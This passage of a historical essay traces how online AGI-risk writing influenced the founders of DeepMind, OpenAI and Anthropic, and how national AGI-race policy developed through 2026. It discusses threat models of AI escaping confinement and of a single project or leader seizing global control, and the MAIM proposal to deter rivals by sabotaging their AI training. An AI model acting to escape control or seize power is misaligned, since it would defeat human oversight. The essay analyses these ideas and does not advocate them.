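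Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) places the decisive conversation at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis had planned to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess, and told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. The accounts are consistent if Thiel invited Hassabis to his house after the conference. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind with Thiel and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, presumably Legg.

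So the evidence for a financial link is good, and the money came when few investors would fund work on AGI. Nobody can know whether DeepMind would have found another backer. The investment is also weak evidence of what Thiel believed. He later called the gloomy side of the AI debate "black-pilled and Luddite", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*.

Retellings tend to exaggerate the community's role. One post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, gave the impression that the two men had funded the company from the start. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, replied that this was "moderately misleading". His fund had missed the first funding round, invested in the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

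### What Altman and Musk read

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, when he began writing about AI. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, which called for regulation, he thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. The posts are strong evidence of what reached Altman, because he named the book and the readers himself, three months before he proposed the lab that became OpenAI.

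In his best-known tribute to Yudkowsky, posted on Twitter in February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested, helping DeepMind to raise money and playing a "critical" part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent years warning against such projects, so Altman was also teasing him and had a reason to exaggerate. Altman was not present when DeepMind raised its money, but he did know why he had started OpenAI. Even so, Yudkowsky could have been critical to that decision without persuading Altman of anything, by helping to create DeepMind, the rival that worried him.

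Thiel, an investor whom DeepMind had met through Yudkowsky's conference, connects DeepMind to OpenAI. The Free Beacon's review describes him as a mentor to Altman and Yudkowsky, and in June 2015 Altman wrote that Thiel was "very involved" at Y Combinator. Hagey reports that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI. Those conversations thus helped to convince Altman that DeepMind needed competition. OpenAI named Thiel among its donors when it launched.

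Elon Musk, OpenAI's other co-chair, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But when he explained his motives to a jury in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, he described a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". The word, usually spelled "speciesist", means someone who unfairly favours their own species. Musk said he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *Terminator*. He also compared superhuman AI to a very smart child, whom a parent cannot control for ever but can teach to be honest and good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

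According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said that during the alleged argument he asked Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. De Garis had predicted that people with this view, whom he called Cosmists, would one day fight a war over it, and Yudkowsky had come close to holding it in 1998. But Musk is the only source for this exchange, and he was describing an eleven-year-old conversation in a lawsuit from which he stood to gain. His account also leaves out Altman, who proposed the lab in writing and got the first reply "Probably worth a conversation" from Musk.

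KQED reported that the court ruled against Musk. The dispute was about a charity, so the ruling does not settle where anyone's ideas came from. The trial mattered to historians mainly because it made the founders' private messages public.

### A race against Google

The earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is one Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

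Vinge had argued in 1993 that banning an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Altman began from the same premise but named a specific competitor and concluded that he should get there first himself, a conclusion Vinge had avoided. Altman cites nobody, and he could easily have learned from business that competitors will not wait. But he had read Bostrom's chapters on this subject a few months before.

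The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a race between countries, but Altman's plan was nothing like that. A nonprofit would own the technology on behalf of the world, and he proposed that five people should decide how to use it in unclear cases: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. This was a race between projects, and the messages that followed treat it as one:

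- *November 2015.* Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending.
- *December 2015.* On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.
- *February 2016.* Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and put its chance of creating a true "deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%.
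- *January 2018.* He told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".
- *December 2018.* Musk, who had left the board that February, put the chance of OpenAI remaining relevant without dramatic change at 0%, "Not 1%".

The rivalry also changed what kind of organisation OpenAI was. Musk and Altman had wanted a nonprofit because they distrusted AI controlled by companies that needed to make money. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), by December 2016 Musk was telling colleagues at another of his firms that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it made people work with less urgency. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, added in 2018 that a lab too poor to compete could make things worse by publishing, because Google could copy its work and run it on far more computers. OpenAI created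 a company with capped profits in 2019. In 2020 Altman defended its deal with Microsoft by saying that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

The founders knew the standard objection to racing. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, who led OpenAI with its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. Yudkowsky had made the same point about Americans and al-Qaeda in his 2004 essay. In its charter, published that April, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with a careful project that shared similar values and came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, typically once that project had a better-than-even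 chance of success within two years.

The promise resembles the advice to merge projects that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman drew from their 2013 model. The charter does not cite the model, but Bostrom's book had made the argument familiar in the drafters' field. The promise was hard to enforce because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough, and its founders had so far shown no sign of thinking that DeepMind was careful enough.

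### One exchange about China

Countries come up as competitors once in the collected messages. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling this "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and set out a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a "Government project (when: ??)".

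China had little to do with the change of course, as the order of events shows. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported a conversation in which Musk said that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might no longer be. The day before the article arrived, Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the lab's next tasks. Musk's own wording suggests that China was one more reason for something they were already doing. Musk's fear, moreover, was of theft rather than of China building AGI first by its own efforts.

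Brockman's third stage shows that by 2017 a founder expected the state to take over, as Davis had predicted on the Extropians list in 1999 and Hibbard had in 2005. Brockman gave no date, and he gave no reason in the public text, though the passage that follows is blacked out.

This evidence is biased because lawyers chose the exhibits for a lawsuit over a charity, and OpenAI released other messages to defend itself. The founders may have discussed China more often by phone or in emails that neither side needed. But both sides had ample opportunity to include such discussions, and what they produced is overwhelmingly about Google.

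### Openness and an "AGI dictatorship"

Bostrom had argued that a single project would probably end up in control of the world. OpenAI's founders accepted that the danger was real, and at first they wanted AI to be spread widely rather than held by a single careful project. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. Brockman later explained that many AIs of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. More and Hanson had placed similar hopes in trade and competition.

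An argument from the online community soon reached them by e-mail. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI code would not solve the safety problem and might be "very dangerous". For the details he linked to a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog by Scott Alexander, who had become known for his writing on LessWrong. (The sender's name is redacted in the published e-mail, but The Verge's description of the trial exhibit identifies him as Hassabis.) Musk forwarded the e-mail to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within an hour.

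Sutskever accurately summarised the post, which concerns a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast one. If that happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything lets someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the word "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

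No other document shows the community's reasoning reaching the companies so directly. A blogger from Yudkowsky's circle made an argument about takeoff speed, the head of DeepMind passed it on, and OpenAI's chief scientist used it to explain what the organisation's name meant. The argument may not have changed the chief scientist's mind. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term for recruitment. A lab in a race would benefit from secrecy whatever the speed of a takeoff. Hassabis also had an interest in discouraging a competitor whose openness helped it to hire.

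If one project might win everything, its leader becomes a danger too. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and in 2016 he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The ring image comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, not from any mailing list. In the novel, the ring corrupts whoever holds it. By February 2018 Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis thought a good future very unlikely unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. She urged Musk to try, but he doubted that he could.

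Musk's partners had meanwhile begun to fear him. In the 2017 talks about a for-profit company, he asked for more than half the shares and "unequivocally" for initial control, though he said this would change quickly. He would appoint four members of the board, which he thought should have about 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that September that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later.

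Den Otter's wish to be the first Power had led to the same impasse in 1999. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's founders had read him, and people who believe that one winner will take everything can develop this distrust on their own.

### Computers as a reason to believe

Sutskever's confidence that AGI was near came from experiments. He had helped build the image-recognition program that made neural networks famous in 2012. In an e-mail of 12 July 2017 he argued that the earliest and simplest ideas about AI had been right, and that researchers had lacked only the hardware to prove it. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train. He reasoned that researchers lose track of what they are testing if training takes longer, and build a bigger model if it takes less time, so the speed of their computers limits what they can discover.

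He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and believed one Google group had about 100,000. He thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He allowed two to four more years to find the algorithm.

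The scene resembles Vinge's, in which researchers were "just tweaking some parameters". Sutskever, however, got there by extrapolating from his own field's results, and he expected progress too soon, predicting that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. The e-mail also explains why the race became so expensive. If hardware determines who makes the discoveries, a lab that cannot buy it will lose, whatever its members think about superintelligence. Someone who had never read the Extropians' archive could conclude from Sutskever's figures that OpenAI had to raise billions.

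### Anthropic's founders

In October 2013, more than seven years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued with Yudkowsky in person. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a transcript of the conversation. Holden Karnofsky had called the meeting. He was a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. He said he often talked with Amodei and another researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed to them.

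Yudkowsky thought that a safe AI had to be designed for safety from the ground up. Amodei tested this by supposing that within 10 or 20 years Google would sell a vision system that could fly a plane or guide a robot, built with opaque statistical methods like those of a neural network. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI, or whether its methods already made it unsafe.

Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use the vision program. He worried about parts of a system that choose actions, and most about parts that rewrite the system, because one error there could permanently twist its goals. He would also be nervous if the vision program came from a "boiling soup of mutating algorithms" that nobody understood and that sometimes broke out of its confinement. Amodei doubted that Google would build anything like that, because it would be bad engineering even if safety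 were ignored. Yudkowsky agreed that very few existing programs fitted his description, but said he would worry much more about ordinary programs running on a computer the size of the Moon.

The transcript is strong evidence that Amodei knew the arguments well but poor evidence that they converted him, since he thought some of them were wrong. Yudkowsky said that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AGI project that was about to destroy the world, and that the community he was gathering was meant more to do research than to influence other people. Amodei, who was listening, later ran one of the largest AGI projects in the world.

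In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues, including the future Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, published a widely read paper on preventing accidents in machine-learning systems. They argued that researchers could study the problem productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. Like Legg, Amodei took up the problem Yudkowsky cared about and looked for answers in the kind of AI people were actually building.

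Other ties run through effective altruism. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board while Dario Amodei worked there. In 2017 Karnofsky was "irked" by OpenAI's plans to make a profit and potentially offered more money if it remained a nonprofit, according to Zilis's notes on a talk with Altman. The Verge reports that Karnofsky is married to Dario's sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's founders, and now works at the company. Tallinn invested at the start this time, leading Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

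These facts show ties of family, friendship and funding. It would take evidence about what each of Anthropic's founders believed to show that they set up the company because of what they had read on LessWrong, as many people infer. Their backgrounds do not suggest a single source. Jack Clark had been a technology journalist. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist who, with Amodei and others, showed in 2020 that language models improve predictably as they get more data, computing power and internal connections. These measurements of existing models gave them their own reason to expect very capable AI soon.

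## The national AGI race in government policy, 2016–2026

Governments began talking about a race for AI around 2017, but American officials said little about a race for AGI until late 2024. Officials can try to lead in AI because they want markets and better weapons, as planners did in the 1980s, without believing that anyone will build a superintelligence. The claim that the first country to get AGI will dominate all the others came later, and several of its proponents had worked in AI laboratories or with AI safety researchers.

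### A race for AI without AGI

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The online communities played a distant part, because DeepMind had found an early investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. But a foreign company had beaten China's champion at a game invented in China, and Chinese officials did not need a theory of superintelligence to react to that.

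The plan set targets for an industry, and *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) gave the 2030 target as $1.5 trillion. The paper also reported that most Chinese AI researchers thought AGI was too distant for its special risks to need much attention, though a few well-known ones opposed building it.

American officials also showed little interest in AGI. In October 2016 the Obama administration concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, said it was too early to decide what the government should do about AGI. In 2018 the first Trump administration set up a committee on AI and said it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts".

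In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned, but journalists quoted this part much less often. Cade had written almost the same thing in 1966, and the head of a nuclear power could easily think of it on his own. Three days later Musk wrote on Twitter that he thought competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Musk had sent his colleagues an article about the Chinese plan that July. In 2017, then, alarm about competition between countries was passing from governments to an AI founder.

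Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March 2021 the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI, and recommended staying at least two generations ahead in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, citing concerns about weapons and surveillance. OpenAI released ChatGPT several weeks later.

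The chip policy has one link to the communities through Jason Matheny, a member of Schmidt's commission who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2019 he used a large grant from Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky then ran, to found a research centre at Georgetown University that published studies of chip controls. He joined the White House staff in 2021. Some of the people around this policy therefore knew the arguments about superintelligence well, but they may not have acted on them, because fear of Chinese weapons is enough to explain the rules.

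### The Foresight workshop

In 2018 the Foresight Institute, which had hosted Gubrud's paper on arms races 21 years earlier, held a workshop on AGI and the great powers. Its participants had strong links to the people who had discussed the subject online:

- *Nanotechnology.* Christine Peterson, who co-founded Foresight with Drexler, and Mark Miller, an old collaborator of his.
- *AI safety.* Shulman and Armstrong, who had written the 2013 model of a race with Bostrom, as well as Tallinn and two members of Yudkowsky's institute.
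- *The laboratories.* Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, including Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic.

None of the roughly fifty people listed named a government as their employer. The workshop is strong evidence that people from these three circles were discussing a national race together, but it does not show that any official was following the discussion.

Duettmann and colleagues expected a race for AGI to be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race. Hardly anyone wants to launch a nuclear attack, whereas the prospect of large profits makes AGI attractive. Bombs and rockets used to be so expensive that only governments could build them, but the cost of developing AI was falling and researchers shared much of their work. Inspectors can find nuclear sites by satellite, but they would struggle to tell a dangerous AI program from a useful one.

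The point about cost is weaker now, because the leading laboratories need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. The white paper's argument about rival countries has held up better. According to the paper, as one country gets closer to AGI, its rivals have more reason to stop it, "potentially at all costs". Promising that the AI is safe and will benefit everyone would not reassure them, because such a promise is hard to prove and they may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

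In their white paper, Duettmann and colleagues saw little sign that countries were already racing for AGI. They cited a 2017 survey that had looked for every project trying to build AGI and found 45. Just over half were in the United States. The few in China or Russia had strong ties to Western organisations or to international science. Hardly any of the 45 had military connections. They also predicted that Congress, the White House and the courts would largely ignore the issue in the near future.

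They warned that experts on both sides tend to exaggerate, partly to win attention, and that the exaggerations reinforce each other until the hostility becomes real. On the next page they repeated what looks like one such exaggeration, that China had "severely outspent" the American government, and quoted figures of $150 billion for China's five-year plan and $1.2 billion for unclassified American programmes in 2016. Even if both figures were right, they compare five years of Chinese spending with one year of American spending. The $150 billion also matches the 2017 plan's target for the size of China's core AI industry in 2030, so somebody had probably mistaken a target for industry sales for a government budget.

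### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, which dismissed him that April, and before that for a charitable fund linked to effective altruism. His connection to the world of AI safety is therefore easy to trace. Unlike most people in it, he concluded that the United States had to win. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

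- Superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.
- In 1991 an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.
- Nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.
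- China could still catch up, by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing the designs of American AI.

Gubrud had warned in 1997 that the Iraq war was no guide to a war between equals. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would make the two sides unequal, but the lead would have to last long enough for factories to turn new designs into weapons. His claim about nuclear weapons is the most doubtful. The political scientist James Fearon disputes it in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every warhead on the first attempt, without having tested the plan in real conditions, while the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect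 its systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge lead in AGI could not safely invade another nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner also argued for a large lead on safety grounds. A country two months ahead would have no time for caution, he reasoned, but one two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its AI. He thought a treaty would collapse because each side would be tempted to break out and finish first. He therefore wanted the democracies to get well ahead and then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI in return for accepting safety rules.

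The 2013 model supports part of this. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.8, but doubling the enmity as well brings it back to 0.4. Aschenbrenner asked for a longer lead while telling his readers that a Chinese victory could end freedom for good. If they believed him, their increased enmity could cancel the safety gained from a longer lead.

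A national lead also helps only if somebody can use it. Suppose one American company is two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only one month ahead of another American company. If it pauses for six months, its American rival overtakes it. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the work before the end of the decade. That would remove this problem but give a single government all the power he feared a dictator would have.

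### A call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The recommendation was first on its list and put the national race for AGI into official language. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than a secret government laboratory, and wanted the Pentagon to give the companies' orders its highest priority.

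Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, promoted the idea publicly. He advised the head of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, and later became a senior official at the State Department. The commission made its call five months after *Situational Awareness* was published. People in Washington had read it and Ivanka Trump had recommended it online, so Aschenbrenner may well have influenced the commission. But the timing and the shared comparison with the Manhattan Project are weak evidence of this, because Altman had made the same comparison in 2015, and a commission that Congress set up to watch China was likely to favour competition anyway.

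### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known objection came from people who also took superintelligence seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that such a project would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. Their paper with Schmidt combined the defence officials' concern about competition with the safety researchers' concern about losing control.

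Hendrycks and colleagues argued that if a country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to fail or succeed. If the country loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dictate to everyone else. Rivals could hack its computers to sabotage its AI training, or bomb its data centres, and this threat should deter any country from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claimed that it already described the position of the leading powers.

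They imagined the American project as a desert compound full of AI chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. They said China could watch it by satellite and would not "sit idle" until the project was finished. The compound is their own illustration, but a programme spread across companies' data centres would also be visible.

They feared the danger Good had described, and cited him and Turing as sources for the idea. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They also worried that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10% because losing to a rival seemed just as bad. Before the first atomic test, they wrote, the physicist Arthur Compton had set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere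 at three in a million.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading about timing. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate. Sabotage works only until the rival's AI becomes strong enough to resist it, and a country that relies on sabotage cannot be sure when that will happen. MAIM therefore puts pressure on countries to strike early, which is the instability Gubrud feared.

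Sabotage may also achieve little. Destroying a data centre would delay its owner by months, but the researchers and the software would survive, and the owner could rebuild underground. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed placing data centres far from cities, letting rivals see into them and agreeing in advance on how each side would respond to a threat. These measures would make an attack less likely to start a wider war. They would be hard to combine with the paper's other advice, to protect AI systems from theft, because inspectors would need to see some of the information that the security is meant to protect.

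Before 2025, the Foresight workshop had already described rivals with a strong reason to stop whoever was about to finish. There is no evidence that Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang took the idea from the workshop. They added the claim that this danger could keep the peace.

### Whether China was racing for AGI

Critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report gave almost no evidence for its main premise, that the Chinese government was racing for AGI. The government's plans were mostly about using AI in industry and public services. In August 2025 the State Council issued another plan, "AI Plus", which aimed to put AI into most of the economy by 2030. It was ambitious, but it was more like a plan to spread electricity than a plan to build a decisive weapon.

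The critics also claimed that talk of a race helps to create one. The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it encourages governments to neglect safety and treat each other as enemies. Tomasik had worried about the same effect in 2013. There is a precedent from the Cold War. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built more missiles although it was already ahead.

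Those who believed in the race had several replies. Chinese companies did want AGI, whatever the government wanted. The founder of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025, had said AGI was his goal. A month later, the head of Alibaba called it his company's main aim. A government can also adopt a company's goal quickly and might keep the decision secret. And a country that wants the best AI for its factories needs many of the same chips, researchers and models as one that wants superintelligence.

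Aschenbrenner accepted that China had not yet mobilised, but predicted that it would once its leaders understood what AGI meant. Evidence about China's plans in 2024 can't refute that prediction. He published it on a free website that anyone in Beijing could read, so he was helping to bring about what he predicted.

The evidence fits a race between companies, some of them Chinese, better than a race between two governments for AGI. The difference affects what a treaty could achieve, because a government that mainly wants useful products gives up little by agreeing not to build a superintelligence, unlike one that expects to use it to rule the world.

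By 2025 the AGI race was an ordinary subject for specialists in international security. RAND, which Matheny was by then running, published its collection under a programme on the geopolitics of AGI whose donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and the contributors disagreed with one another. Sarah Kreps thought the long, uncertain period before AGI was the most dangerous because countries would misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her proposal needs rivals to be open while they compete, but she says less about why they would be. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, thought speed was the problem because it already led companies to cut corners. Karl Mueller added that leaders who falsely believed a rival was about to win could start a war.

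Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubted that ordinary arms control could work, because civilian and military AI are often the same software. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they proposed that leading countries and companies form a cartel. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware, and would shut out firms that refused. Inspectors could then count weapons without reading every company's code. The arrangement would not help against an AGI that a civilian company had built for ordinary work.

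### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official name

President Trump's second administration made winning its central theme in AI policy. In November 2025, his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) set up a programme to use AI for scientific discovery and said America was "in a race for global technology dominance". It compared the mission to the Manhattan Project but directed the Energy Department to run it as a research programme, not as an attempt to build AGI first. A month later, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". Both documents describe a national race, but neither claims that one country's AGI would end it.

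On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that Trump presented competition with China as one the United States had to win, and compared warnings about AI to a hoax. Trump had been asking his social media followers to vote on a new name, and in at least one poll they chose "superior intelligence". Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to refer to the existing idea of superintelligence, a mind beyond human ability.

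The name therefore seems more likely to have come from marketing than from SL4 or Bostrom. Researchers and companies had made the word familiar, so Trump or his advisers could have picked it up almost anywhere. The polls took place while Americans were protesting against data centres and worrying about their jobs, which gave Trump a reason to want a more attractive name.

Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An e-mail spam filter therefore counts as Super Intelligence, because it predicts which messages are junk. Trump's science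 adviser had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to pass, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

Officials have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that half of the twelve projects in one Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use the new term only for systems at or near superintelligence. Lieu was defending the meaning researchers had given the word. If the government uses it for spam filters, officials will find it harder to write a law, or a treaty with China, about the machines the word originally described.

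On the day of the order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could slow a race between these companies a little, since it would burden them all similarly. It places no limit on any other country, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety that same week (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

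In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). De Garis had predicted in 1989 that military powers would judge caution by what the other side might do. But taken literally, Trump's condition is mild. The White House had written in June of ensuring that the United States "continues to dominate globally" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A dominant country could accept a good deal of delay before it fell far behind, and more if China agreed to similar limits.

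## Godlike AI in public speech, 2014–2026

Company founders and investors were describing AI in religious terms to large audiences years before the White House adopted the name "Super Intelligence". In the 1990s, members of the Extropians list had compared superintelligence to a god to make jokes, to convey how much it could do, and to promise rescue. Public speakers have since used the comparison in all these ways, but the first such remark to become famous was a warning.

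### A demon and a church

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at the centenary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Musk wanted an international framework to regulate AI.

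Musk was criticizing the man with the holy water for being sure he could control the demon. Vinge had made a similar point in 1993, when he imagined a prisoner who talks his slower-thinking masters into letting him out. A demon suits the warning better than a god does, because somebody has to summon a demon and could decide not to. But the comparison gives no reason to think that AI would escape control. Bostrom's book, which Musk had recommended two months earlier, does give reasons.

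The remark was a small part of the event. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* leaves it out and mainly covers Musk's rockets and his plan for a colony on Mars as "insurance" against human extinction on Earth.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded an AI church called Way of the Future as a religious nonprofit in 2015. *Wired* revealed it in September 2017. Its official purpose included the "worship" of a godhead based on AI. That November, Levandowski told *Wired* that people were going to create something that would "effectively be a god". He asked what else anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean a god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes.

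This definition makes "god" a measure of intelligence, but great intelligence is no reason to worship anything. Levandowski's other reasons were mostly practical. He expected machines to take charge of the planet and wanted them to treat people as "beloved elders". He pointed out that people look after their pets but not an animal that bites. On its website, the church proposed to keep track of who had helped the transition, so that the machines could see who was friendly. The plan depended on a being far beyond human understanding rewarding loyalty, as a human ruler might.

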